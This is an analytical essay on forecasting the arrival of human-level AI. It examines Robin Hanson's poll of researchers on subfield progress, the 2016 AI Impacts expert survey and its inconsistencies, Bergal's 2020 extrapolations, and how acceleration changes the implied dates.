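Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, does not answer the objection about surveys. He claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change, but less on how likely that was, which he called an "auxiliary" topic. The rest of the reply is about whether ems would have lives worth valuing. Limiting the book to that conditional question is reasonable, but it meant that he did not defend the poll as a forecast when his best-known critic attacked it.

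### Whether more research brings faster progress

Alexander also objected to the assumption of a constant pace. Even if AI had come only 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years, he argued, progress should speed up with a bigger economy, better supporting technology and more money for AI research. Hanson had anticipated this in the book. "Increases in research funding usually give much less than proportionate increases in research progress," he wrote, citing a 2011 paper by Alston and colleagues.

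Alexander looked up the paper and found that it covered only crop productivity and government funding of agricultural research. He pointed to other research in which public funding often had little effect but private funding usually had much more. He thought a single study of crops was weak support for a claim as surprising as "amount of research does not affect technological progress".

That last phrase is Alexander's wording and goes further than Hanson's. Hanson wrote that progress rises by less than funding does, so it could still rise a good deal. He thought that progress grows roughly as the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about ten times as fast.

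Hanson also had more evidence than Alexander acknowledged. He discusses research funding in three places in the book, and McCluskey found that Alexander had quoted the only one that doesn't also cite Ulku (2004). Ulku's paper, published by the International Monetary Fund, covers all research and development spending in 30 countries, not just spending on farming or by governments. Ulku found that countries with a larger stock of research innovate more, but found no evidence of constant returns, where doubling the stock would double innovation.

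McCluskey tried to compare this with the 16-country study supporting Alexander, but could not tell whether the two disagree. He thought even that study was probably consistent with "less than proportionate". Neither study could settle Hanson's bolder prediction that AI progress would slow down relative to the economy.

Hanson based that prediction partly on his expectation that computer hardware would improve more slowly than before. He believed that better hardware also made better algorithms possible, because Grace had found in a 2013 paper that the two improved at surprisingly similar rates. McCluskey objected that Grace's paper doesn't address whether one causes the other, and that a third factor could be driving both. He gave Hanson's explanation less than a 50% chance of being correct.

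Looking at AI directly, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that patents and publications double about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. In ten years, computing grows 32-fold while papers and patents only double. That is a much smaller return than if output grew with the square root of computing, though the comparison leaves out researchers' contribution, which Douglas and Verstyuk argue is also crucial. The result supports Hanson's claim that returns are less than proportionate. But they also found that many measures of AI progress, including scores on machine learning benchmarks, grew exponentially over long periods, which is hard to reconcile with a constant pace unless one measures progress in doublings.

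Hanson's best answer to Alexander, which doesn't depend on these studies, is that the economy, the technology and the research effort had all been growing before 2012 as well. If the world economy doubled every fifteen years, it would have grown to about two and a half times its size over the twenty years his first respondents described, yet they had noticed no acceleration. Perhaps researchers solve the easier problems first, so the growing effort only just keeps up with the growing difficulty.

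This answer works only while effort grows at about its old rate. If companies suddenly put far more money and computing into AI, progress would speed up even with a square-root return, and an extrapolation from the earlier, quieter decades would give too late a date. Hanson and Alexander could not work out from the studies they argued over how much money would go into AI.

### Which subfield sets the date

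McCluskey took a position between Alexander's and Hanson's. He wrote in favour of Alexander's surveys that careful sampling is one of the main things that separate science from wishful thinking, and in favour of Hanson's poll that people make large errors when they ignore the outside view. To decide between them, he went back to Philip Tetlock's and Nate Silver's advice on forecasting, and concluded that he had asked the wrong question. Tetlock advises forecasters to balance inside and outside views, and neither writer suggests that forecasting contests are won by better sampling or by sticking strictly to the outside view. McCluskey thought people should be glad to have two approaches and want more.

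McCluskey then raised a problem that better sampling could not have fixed. Hanson took the median subfield as his guide, but whether that makes sense depends on what a subfield is. If it is a set of tasks that an intelligent machine has to do, such as seeing or using language, the median is reasonable, and slower subfields may matter even more. But a subfield may instead be one of several competing methods, and if one method works well enough, progress in the others no longer matters. McCluskey gave the example of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection and which by 2016 looked fairly obsolete next to neural networks.

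The two meanings lead to very different dates. If human-level AI needs every subfield, the slowest one sets the date, but if success in the fastest makes the rest obsolete, the fastest could set it. The table applies both rules, and two in between, to the fifteen usable answers in Hanson's poll. It counts from 2020, as AI Impacts did, and treats each answer as a separate subfield.

| What human-level AI requires | Answer that sets the date | Years from 2020 | Year |
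|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest unfinished subfield | Language, 20% in 2013 | 73 | 2093 |
| Half of the subfields | Analogical reasoning, 5% in 2012 | 372 | 2392 |
| Four-fifths of the subfields | Robotics, 5% in 2016 | 376 | 2396 |
| Every subfield | Human-understandable explanation, under 0.5% in 2017 | Over 3,977 | After 5997 |

Hanson's belief that AI needs "most" subfields therefore makes almost no difference to the result. Because so many people said 5%, raising the requirement from half of the subfields to four-fifths adds only four years, though raising it to all of them adds a further 3,600 or more. Using the fastest subfield instead of the median makes the date three centuries earlier, a difference about as large as the gap between Hanson's poll and the date surveys.

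The argument is partly about what intelligence consists of. Hanson told AI Impacts in an interview that minds are smart because they contain many tools, each useful for a limited range of things. He thought the same was true of firms, nations and school subjects, where most of the value comes from many small things. If that's right, no single success will make the other subfields obsolete, and the median estimate, or a slower one, is the sensible guide. Someone who thinks a few powerful general methods underlie intelligence should give more weight to the fastest subfields. Hanson said that examples of a single big innovation greatly improving a system's performance could change his mind.

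The poll contains a little evidence for his side. Two respondents said that programs for constraint satisfaction had reached or passed human level some twenty years earlier, yet research on language and robotics was still necessary. McCluskey's second case therefore requires a subfield that both finishes early and produces a method that works on other subfields' problems. Hanson's poll could not have identified such a subfield, because he asked people how far their field had come, not how widely its methods applied.

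McCluskey also doubted Hanson's rule that people should judge a field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier. The rule excludes passing fads, but researchers sometimes change what they work on because they have learned what works. He thought AI had been so immature twenty years earlier that many of its subfields were probably dead ends, and slow progress in those is a poor reason to expect slow progress in AI overall.

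McCluskey gave about a 15% chance that Hanson was basically right about when AI of the usual kind would arrive, given his assumptions about ems. Hanson later gave a date earlier than the median of his poll. When The Blaze asked six people for the year by which they were 50% confident that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain, he said 2150. The question did not rule out ems, so he may have been counting them.

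## The 2016 survey that asked for both dates and fractions

Hanson and his critics had been comparing different people's answers to different questions. In the spring of 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, working with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, asked one group both kinds of question. They invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports that 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted answered (21%).

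The team tried to avoid attracting only people with strong views about the future by leaving the survey's subject out of the invitation, keeping the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, and paying $250 to every tenth person who finished. They also looked up the careers of 399 researchers who had not replied. They describe the differences in citations and seniority as small, which slightly understates them. The researchers who didn't reply had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6 for those who did, and a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand samples. The survey therefore somewhat under-represents the experienced people whose judgement Hanson trusted most.

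This probably had little effect on the direct answers, because seniority did not predict when respondents expected human-level AI. It could have affected answers to the fraction question more, because the longest-serving respondents gave fractions that imply much later dates.

The sample also represents only one subfield of AI, machine learning, whereas none of the named respondents in Hanson's poll answered for that subfield. In a later version of the paper, the team compares its results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked a wider range of experts a nearly identical question about dates. Walsh's median year for an even chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 in the machine learning survey. The medians are close enough to suggest that machine learning researchers had no unusual view of the date, but they don't show that these researchers would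 judge past progress as other AI researchers do.

### Three routes to one forecast

The team asked about human-level AI in three ways because they suspected that the wording of any single question would bias the answers. They asked some respondents directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others about a list of occupations, and then about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The third way was to ask Hanson's fraction question.

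The survey assigned questions to respondents at random. In the opening part, most got the HLMI question and the rest got the occupations. Within each group, half gave the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of success within certain numbers of years. The fraction question came in the fourth of seven parts. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has three sets of questions labelled as part four, covering the fraction, what drives AI progress, and disagreements among researchers. About a third of the sample seems to have received each set, and 111 people answered the fraction question.

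This design removes a doubt about the comparison with Hanson's poll. If two randomly chosen groups from the same population give very different answers, the cause is the questions or chance, not the kind of person who agreed to answer. But the design can't show how often individuals contradict themselves. Everyone who answered the fraction question had already answered some version of a date question, but probably fewer than half had been asked for the year in which HLMI would have an even chance of existing.

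### How the fraction question differed from Hanson's

Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the way the area had come from where it stood when they started to roughly human-level ability at its tasks. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first half of those years, faster in the second half, or about the same in both.

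Hanson had asked only veterans, and about a fixed period of twenty years. The 2016 survey asked each respondent about progress during their own time in the area, so the same percentage can imply very different dates. A researcher who sees 10% progress in five years has 45 years left at that pace, while one who sees 10% in twenty years has 180. The median career among respondents was only six years. Someone with six years in an area who reports 13% progress implies a date 40 years away, as does a twenty-year veteran who reports 33%.

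A short period also gives more weight to recent events. Someone who entered an area in 2010 was describing only 2010 to 2016, when three of Hanson's later respondents had noticed a speed-up. The newer researchers' answers are a better basis for a forecast than the veterans' longer record if the faster pace was going to last, but a worse one if it was a temporary boom. The question about halves can show that the pace changed, but not by how much, and a "half" could mean three years for one person and ten for another.

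The team also dropped Hanson's rule about judging a field by its older definition. Their point C refers to the tasks "studied in this area", which most people would probably take to mean the tasks studied now. Respondents could therefore leave out problems the area had abandoned, and might also leave out those it had solved. The survey's advantage was that everyone read the same written question in private, without Hanson there to influence the answers.

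### Every task before every job

The median respondent who gave years for HLMI put a 50% chance on it arriving within 40 years, by 2056. Published accounts also give 2057, apparently because they count from 2017. This median is later than those in the earlier surveys, which ranged from 2035 to 2050. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) found this surprising after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, but less so because her team had used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's.

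The median for full automation of labour was 90 years. AI Impacts gives these medians for both targets:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked |
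| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% |

In the paper, Grace and colleagues instead emphasise estimates of 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The simple medians are easier to interpret, but both methods put HLMI before full automation.

That order contradicts the literal definitions. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, or is itself one complicated task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and every other job. Full automation must then arrive no later than HLMI, so it must be at least as likely to arrive by any given year. Instead, respondents thought HLMI was a thousand times more likely than full automation to arrive within twenty years.

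The answers about particular occupations make the problem plainer. The median respondent expected machines to have an even chance of matching truck drivers in 10 years, retail salespeople in 13.5, surgeons in 30 and AI researchers in 50. So one group put a single occupation ten years later than the other group put every task. Respondents also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go, and gave it a median of 100 years, which is ten years *after* the median for all occupations. (A summary table in the paper gives 100 years for full automation, which would remove this second conflict but not the first.)

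McCluskey (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, called the results bizarre because they implied about 75 years in which machines could do every task but not every job. He supposed that some occupations consist mostly of having status. That is true of some jobs, but under both definitions, respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

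Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also found a gap of more than sixty years in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so it was not an accident of one sample. They write that they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities, and the 2016 answers help to judge some of them.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Perhaps those who answered about occupations expected a catastrophe to delay everything. But they would have to be 99.9% sure of such a catastrophe within twenty years to lower a 10% chance over that period to 0.01%, and hardly any researchers can have believed that.

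Respondents may also have thought of "tasks" as mental work and of "occupations" as including physical work, which might need much better robots. This may explain part of the gap. But they expected surgeons to be automated twenty years before AI researchers, who work mostly at a desk, so physical skill can't have been their only reason for expecting some jobs to last.

It seems more likely that the examples caused the difference than that respondents ignored the instruction about adoption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had considered four particular jobs and tried to think of one that would be especially hard to automate. Those who answered about HLMI had no such list and could give a date without picturing the hardest task. Still, some respondents may have ignored the instruction, since "full automation of labour" sounds like a description of the economy, and the answers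 can't rule this out.

This would fit Hanson's view that people notice more obstacles when they think about particular cases. In 2019 he recalled a survey with inconsistent dates for tasks and jobs, which was almost certainly this one.

### Years or probabilities

Answers also shifted with the other change in wording, which looks even more harmless. An expert who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 40 years should answer "40 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 40 years. The median answer was 40 years among respondents who gave years, but only a 30% chance within 40 years among those who gave probabilities.

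The direct comparison is possible only because the HLMI question mistakenly asked for the chance within 40 years, not the 50 that the team had intended and used for the occupations. If the probability kept rising by one percentage point a year, as it did between the answers for 20 and 40 years, it would reach 50% after about 60 years. This extrapolates roughly from only three medians, but it suggests that changing the form of the question moved the date by something like two decades.

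The effect was large for some of the other targets. Respondents who gave years expected a 50% chance that AI research would be automated within 50 years, while those who gave probabilities put that chance at only 10%. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, one group gave a 90% chance within ten years and the other 55%. Both groups gave truck driving a 50% chance within ten years. Perhaps people had firmer opinions about self-driving vehicles, which were already on test roads, than about the distant future of their own profession.

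Many respondents had probably not worked out a view of HLMI before the survey. A third said they had given little or very little thought to when it would arrive, and they had about 12 minutes for the whole questionnaire. Someone who has to produce an estimate on the spot may start from the number in the question, choosing a year that seems reasonable for "50%" or a probability that seems reasonable for "40 years", without checking one against the other.

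Nobody knew which form produced better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. But the form of the question also affected the results of earlier surveys. Their medians all came from people who had been asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and that form tends to give earlier dates. If Müller and Bostrom had instead asked for the chance of human-level AI by 2040, their respondents would probably have sounded less confident.

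### No single direct answer

Researchers also disagreed widely when they answered the same question. In the averaged curves, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 30 years for respondents who took their first degree in Asia, and in 74 years for those who took it in North America. Yet more than half of the respondents asked about disagreement thought their views on when HLMI would exist differed "not much" from those of the typical AI researcher.

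In 2016, the date AI researchers gave when asked directly could be 40 years away, perhaps 60, or 90, depending on whether the question was about tasks or jobs and whether it asked for years or probabilities. It is therefore misleading to speak of a single date. This weakens the case against Hanson's method, since critics can't treat "a few decades" as a settled expert forecast that the fractions have to match. Any claim that the fractions reveal a contradiction is equally weak, because researchers contradicted one another on the date questions alone.

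AI Impacts later extrapolated from the 2016 fraction answers, assuming constant progress, and got a median of 2056, the same year as the median for HLMI. If the group had compared that result with the median for full automation of labour, it would have found the extrapolated date half a century too early.

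## The 2020 analysis: implied dates from decades to centuries

Asya Bergal worked out that date for AI Impacts in April 2020, alongside the figure of 372 years for Hanson's poll. She had 111 answers to the fraction question from the 2016 survey and used 107 of them. She extrapolated each one at a constant rate and subtracted four years so that the count would start from 2020. A researcher with the median career of six years who answered 13% comes out at

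6/0.13 − 6 − 4 = 46 − 10 = 36

which is also the median of all 107 results. But people who had worked in their area for a long time gave answers that imply much later dates:

| Who answered | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
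| Broad areas, such as machine learning | 69 (as published) | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow areas, such as robotics | 70 (as published) | 44 | 2064 |

The 38 people with at least ten years in their area include the eight with at least twenty. Four of the 107 answers implied more than 1,000 years, and three of those came from people with at least ten years' experience.

Bergal left out the four answers from people who said their area had covered 100% of the distance or more, because she wanted to know how much progress remained in areas still short of human level. Leaving them out fits badly with her rule that the median subfield sets the date, since a finished subfield is still one of the subfields. Counting the four as having no years left would make little difference, though, because the median would move down by only two places in the ranking of the other 107.

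She also took the median across respondents rather than across subfields. Respondents named 42 areas, and each area counts once for every respondent who worked in it, so an area with dozens of respondents gets more weight than an area with one.

### The match with the direct forecast

Hanson's method gave centuries when he used it, but in Bergal's analysis it gave 2056, the same date as asking for one directly. This shows that the fraction question doesn't generally produce long timelines. It is weaker evidence that 2056 is right, because the match was probably luck.

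The two questions were about different events. HLMI requires machines to do every task, while the extrapolation gives the date when, in half of the cases, software would be roughly as good as people at the tasks in one area. Someone with consistent views should expect the event in the extrapolation to happen before HLMI.

The match also depended on who was in the sample. Almost two-thirds of the respondents had worked in their area for less than ten years, and their answers pulled the median towards 24 years. If the survey had included more long-serving researchers, whom it under-represented, the implied date would have been later, but the direct median would probably have stayed the same.

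### Broad and narrow areas

Bergal guessed that progress in machine learning as a whole would be a better guide to general AI than progress in one part of it. She therefore separated people who had named a broad field, such as "machine learning" or "deep learning", from those who had named a more specific one, such as natural language processing.

The published sizes of these two groups can't both be right, because they add up to 139 and the sample had 107 people. The number of respondents with under ten years in their area is also 69, so somebody may have copied that figure into the count of broad answers by mistake. In that case, there were 37 broad answers. The other details fit one sample divided in two. Three broad answers and one narrow one implied more than 1,000 years, matching the four in the whole sample. The medians don't show which count is wrong, because the overall median of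 36 lies between the group medians of 32 and 44 whichever group is larger. AI Impacts updated the page in September 2020 but left the counts unchanged.

The list of areas has a similar problem. AI Impacts calls it complete, but it has 25 entries, including one repeat, rather than the 42 areas mentioned in the text. These discrepancies don't affect the comparison by tenure, where the groups add up correctly (69 + 38 = 107). The medians for broad and narrow areas are less reliable until someone recounts the answers.

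Bergal pointed out that if human-level machine learning means human-level performance in each of its parts, the broad date should be later than the narrow one. If the medians are right, it was twelve years earlier. Respondents had made a similar mistake about tasks and occupations. Hanson's theory that people overlook obstacles when they think abstractly would explain both. A difference in tenure might also explain the twelve-year gap, since people who called their area "deep learning" in 2016 may have worked in it for only a few years, and short tenures went with early dates. Bergal did not compare broad and narrow answers from people with equal tenure.

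It is also unclear what some respondents meant by human level. About half of the listed areas are methods rather than abilities. Manifold learning, for example, is a way of finding simple structure in complicated data, and people have no everyday skill at it for software to match. A researcher in that area who answered "10%" must have had another goal in mind, perhaps how well programs that use the method recognise images. McCluskey's distinction between tasks and competing methods, which he had raised against Hanson's poll, applies at least as much here.

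### How acceleration changes an implied date

All of these dates assume that progress continues at its average speed, but most respondents said the speed had changed. According to the text of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 67% had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the area and 10% in the first half. A table in the paper gives 65% and 11%, with 24% seeing no difference. AI Impacts found that a majority reported acceleration in every group it looked at, including people with at least twenty years in their area.

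AI Impacts warned that its dates may be too late if acceleration continues, but did not calculate by how much. The correction can be very large. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance in the last twenty years, and its speed doubles every twenty years. It covers 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three twenty-year periods, which brings it to 75% after sixty years. The last quarter takes about eight more years, for a total of 68, compared with 380 at a constant speed.

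For a fraction *f* covered in *n* years and a speed that doubles every *d* years, the general formula is

years remaining = *d* × log₂[1 + (1 − *f*)/*f* × (1 − 2^(−*n*/*d*))]

With *n* = 20 it gives these results. They are pure arithmetic, since neither survey asked anyone for a doubling time:

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
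|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 | 20 | 11 |

At a constant speed, answers of 5% and 10% imply dates 200 years apart. If the speed doubles every ten years, the dates are only about ten years apart. Experts probably can't tell 5% from 10%, but this matters much less if progress keeps accelerating. The doubling time matters instead, and the available answers give almost no information about it. Someone with six years in an area would have ticked "the second half" if it had twice as much progress as the first, which means the speed was doubling every three years, or if it had only 20% more, which means doubling every eleven years or so.

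If progress accelerates, the extrapolation also no longer matches the direct forecast. The typical answer of 13% in six years leaves 40 years at a constant speed, 23 if the speed doubles every twenty years, and 17 if it doubles every ten. Counting from 2016, the two accelerating cases give 2039 and 2033, well before the direct median of 2056. So the two methods agree only if the speed-up that two-thirds of the respondents had noticed was about to stop. Some respondents may have expected that, while others may never have connected what they had seen in their own area with the date they gave for HLMI.

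### Whether the speed-up could last

The 2016 survey has some indirect evidence on this, because it asked a different part of the sample what drives progress. According to the medians AI Impacts published, respondents thought AI would have made 30% less progress over the previous decade with half as much research effort. Hanson's square-root rule predicts almost the same loss, 29%. On either estimate, doubling the speed of progress every decade by hiring alone would require roughly quadrupling the number of researchers every decade.

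Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if hardware had become only five times cheaper in ten years, instead of the 20 times stated in the question. The median answer was 50% less. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall is about half of a twentyfold fall, so this answer means that each halving of the cost brings roughly the same amount of progress. If that's right, steadily cheaper hardware keeps AI progressing at a steady pace, and acceleration would need something extra, such as companies spending much more on computing than before.

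These were quick guesses from about 65 to 70 people per question, and they don't account for inputs that reinforce each other. Still, they suggest that a speed-up lasts only while resources keep growing faster than before, so a doubling every five years for several decades is hard to believe.

Constant progress for several centuries is also hard to believe. Suppose AI can keep its old pace only if hardware keeps getting 20 times cheaper every decade. Over 380 years, hardware would have to become about 10^49 times cheaper, far beyond any plausible physical limit. Either progress slows long before then and 380 years is too short, or human-level AI needs far less computing and 380 years is too long. The second seems more likely, since human brains run on a modest amount of energy. Someone who thinks AI is limited more by ideas than by computing power can avoid this problem, but has to explain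 why progress should be steady. Under the same assumption about hardware, the 40-year median requires it to become only about 160,000 times cheaper.

Grace and colleagues asked about the change of pace again in 2023. The median respondent had spent five years in their area, and most respondents again said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time there. AI may have been speeding up throughout, or researchers may tend to be more impressed by recent work, which they remember better and may have contributed to. Hanson's respondents in 2012 had reported a steady pace over twenty years, so not everyone has this tendency, but there were only a handful of them.

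### How large a gap acceleration can explain

Answers from people with at least twenty years in their area imply that human-level AI was 142 years away in 2020, compared with 24 years for people with under ten years of experience. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have happened recently. If so, the more experienced group's averages include many slow years from before the less experienced group entered the field.

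Simple arithmetic limits how much this can explain. Imagine a veteran and a newcomer who work in the same subfield and agree about where it stands and where human level lies. Both see the same distance ahead. Each divides it by the average speed since they started, so

veteran's years remaining / newcomer's years remaining = (veteran's tenure / newcomer's tenure) × (progress the newcomer saw / progress the veteran saw)

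The veteran saw everything that the newcomer saw, plus whatever came earlier. Unless the subfield went backwards, the second factor can't be more than one, so their estimates can differ by at most the ratio of their tenures. For researchers with twenty and five years in the subfield, that is a factor of four, which is reached only if the subfield made no progress in the veteran's first fifteen years.

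Comparing this limit with the survey requires counting from 2016, when people answered. The medians are then 146 and 28 years, a ratio of 5.2. AI Impacts subtracted four years from each, which raises the ratio to 5.9 for no good reason. AI Impacts doesn't give the typical tenure in either group. The median career in the survey was six years, so the median among people with less than ten was probably four or five. If the veterans' median was about 25 years, the limit is between five and a little over six.

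The observed gap is therefore about as large as acceleration could make it. With tenures of four and 25 years, a ratio of 5.2 would require progress to have become about 26 times faster just when the newcomers arrived. If the speed rose smoothly instead, it must have doubled roughly every year and a half for the whole 25 years. If it had kept doubling at that pace, the subfield would have reached human level in about 2020.

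Another way to see the problem is to work out what percentage a typical member of each group would have to give to get that group's median. The tenures in this table are assumptions:

| Group | Median years from 2016 | Assumed tenure | Share covered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 28 | 5 years | 15% |
| At least 10 years | 90 | 15 years | 14% |
| At least 20 years | 146 | 25 years | 15% |

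With tenures of 4, 12 and 20 years, the shares would all be about 12%. People seem to have reported roughly the same percentage whether they were describing five years or 25. Taken literally, this means almost all of the progress came in the last five years. But the same pattern would appear if many people had a general sense that their area had come "a small part of the way" and gave a number to match, without adjusting it for the length of their career. The survey asked for career length in a separate question, and only the person doing the extrapolation had to combine the two answers.

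The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, because other researchers had seen progress in years when, under the first explanation, there was none. Hanson's first respondents thought that their areas had covered 5 to 10% of the distance between 1992 and 2012. Suppose they were right, and the newcomers were also right that about 15% of the remaining distance was covered in the five years before 2016. Someone with 25 years in the area should then have reported 19 to 24%. At a constant pace, the rest would take 81 to 105 years, which is three to four times the newcomers' 28 years. Even such a large speed-up would not fully explain the veterans' 146 years. This calculation combines two polls about different subfields, so it shows only what a plausible amount of acceleration might do.

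### Differences between the people who answered

The limit applies to two people in the same subfield, and the tenure groups covered different ones. The survey's wording probably made this worse. Respondents had to answer about the area in which they had worked longest, so a researcher who had spent fifteen years on graphical models and then moved to deep learning in 2012 had to answer about graphical models. People tend to leave areas that have stalled and join those that are moving fast. The veterans' answers may therefore be mostly about slow areas and the newcomers' mostly about fast ones, in which case the gap could exceed the ratio of tenures even if everyone judged their own area perfectly. Eight veterans are far too few to test this by comparing veterans and newcomers within one area.

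AI Impacts also suggests that less experienced researchers may overestimate how significant progress is. A newcomer has seen few earlier methods become popular and then disappoint, and most of what she knows at first hand is from the last five years. This is plausible, but the survey has no independent measure of progress to check it against. Experienced researchers could equally be underrating new methods that they don't use.

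Researchers who had spent twenty years in their subfield gave answers that implied later dates than the newcomers' answers did. Selection might be expected to have the opposite effect, because researchers who lose hope in a subfield can leave it, so those who stay for twenty years should include fewer pessimists than the newcomers do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

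The figure of 142 years is very uncertain because it is the median of only eight answers. A 93% confidence interval for it runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The comparison between the 69 people with under ten years of experience and the 38 with more is much more reliable. Their medians from 2016 are 28 and 90 years, a ratio of 3.2, which is again close to the likely ratio of tenures. So there is decent evidence that longer experience went with later implied dates, but not that twenty years of experience leads to any particular date.

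### The remaining gap with Hanson's poll

In an email to AI Impacts in February 2020, Hanson asked the group to try limiting its sample to people with at least twenty years in a field, as he had done. When Bergal did so, the median rose, as he had predicted, from 36 years to 142. That is still 230 years short of Hanson's 372. The ratio between the two polls fell from about ten to 2.6, but measured in years, tenure explains only about a third of the difference.

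The remaining difference is smaller than it sounds. For someone with exactly twenty years in an area, a date 142 years after 2020 corresponds to an answer of 12%. The typical answer in Hanson's poll was 5%, and neither group could measure progress precisely enough for the gap between those figures to mean much. Both groups also gave few answers, so the two sets of veterans may not have disagreed at all.

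The choice of subfields could account for some of the remaining difference. AI Impacts notes that none of the machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey answered for analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, both of which were in Hanson's poll. Five answers in AI Impacts' table of his results cover subjects also in the 2016 list: one on probability, two on language, and two on robots. Their median is 239 years from 2020, about halfway between 142 and 372. Five answers can't establish much, but the change is in the direction one would expect if machine learning researchers worked in areas moving faster than the rest of AI.

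We also learn little from the 2016 answers about parts of intelligence that machine learning researchers weren't studying. If human-level AI requires those parts and progress on them is slow, the median of 36 years is too short.

### Seniority and the direct dates

If veterans' experience had made them expect slow progress, they should also have given later dates when asked directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* includes a regression that tests something close to this, estimating how people's dates for HLMI varied with their seniority, citations, gender, region and the form of the question. One standard deviation of extra seniority went with a date about 10% further away, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.47). Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, the date would be only about 42% further away, and at that rate a fivefold gap would take almost five standard deviations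 of seniority.

The comparison isn't exact, because the regression measures seniority from the start of a person's PhD and the fraction question measures years in one area. A professor who had recently changed fields would be senior by the first measure and a newcomer by the second. The two measures must still overlap a good deal, but years in an area are linked to a large difference in implied dates, while years since starting a PhD have no visible link to direct estimates of the date.

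This suggests that few respondents estimated their HLMI dates by extrapolating from past progress in their own subfields. Senior researchers may have expected new methods to make that past progress irrelevant, as Hanson's critics did. Or, as Hanson suspected, they may have answered a question about AI in general without thinking about the problems they knew best.

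## What happened in the polled subfields by 2026

Researchers' reports of past progress may not have shaped their own forecasts, but enough time has passed to check whether those reports would have been a good basis for a forecast. The table shows how far each subfield in Hanson's poll would have come by 2026 if it had kept its average pace from the twenty years before the respondent answered. The respondents did not make these projections themselves, but the projections can be compared with what programs now do.

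| Subfield, respondent and year | Share covered in 20 years | Further gain by 2026 (points) | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 3.5 | 8.5% |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | 7 | 17% |
| Computer-assisted training (Hall, 2013) | Under 1% | Under 0.65 | Under 1.65% |
| Language processing (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 13 | 33% |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 0.6 | Under 1.6% |
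| Early human vision (Meese, 2014) | 5% | 3 | 8% |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 5 | 15% |
| Human-understandable explanation (Husfeldt, 2017) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.23 | Under 0.73% |

Nobody can measure a gain of 3.5 points on a scale without units, but the predicted positions still allow a rough test. The halfway point may vary with the scale a respondent had in mind, but the end point is always human-level performance. If programs match people at nearly everything in a subfield that was predicted to be at 33%, the extrapolation has failed on any of these scales. Intermediate results are much harder to use because their position depends on the scale.

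### Christiano's check in May 2022

In May 2022, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), reviewed six of the older entries. His comment was on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong post about the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hanson had debated years earlier. Christiano called Hanson's forecasting method "crazy" and thought its predictions were failing in most of the subfields he looked at.

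Christiano ran a test for only one entry, Mitchell's. Early in her career she had written Copycat, a program that solves letter-string analogies such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" He picked ten such problems at random from a list and gave them to the language model OpenAI then offered to customers. It got nine right. In the tenth, *a* changes to *ab*, and the model had to change *z* in the same way. It answered *zb*. Christiano presumed that the intended answer was *zy*, since no letter follows *z* and the closest equivalent is to add the one before it.

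The score of nine out of ten comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The choice of problem matters more, because Copycat could already solve many letter-string analogies by the early 1990s, around the start of the twenty years Mitchell was judging. She therefore can't have thought that solving them was most of the way to human analogy-making. Still, Copycat could do nothing else, while OpenAI's model solved the same puzzles without being built for them.

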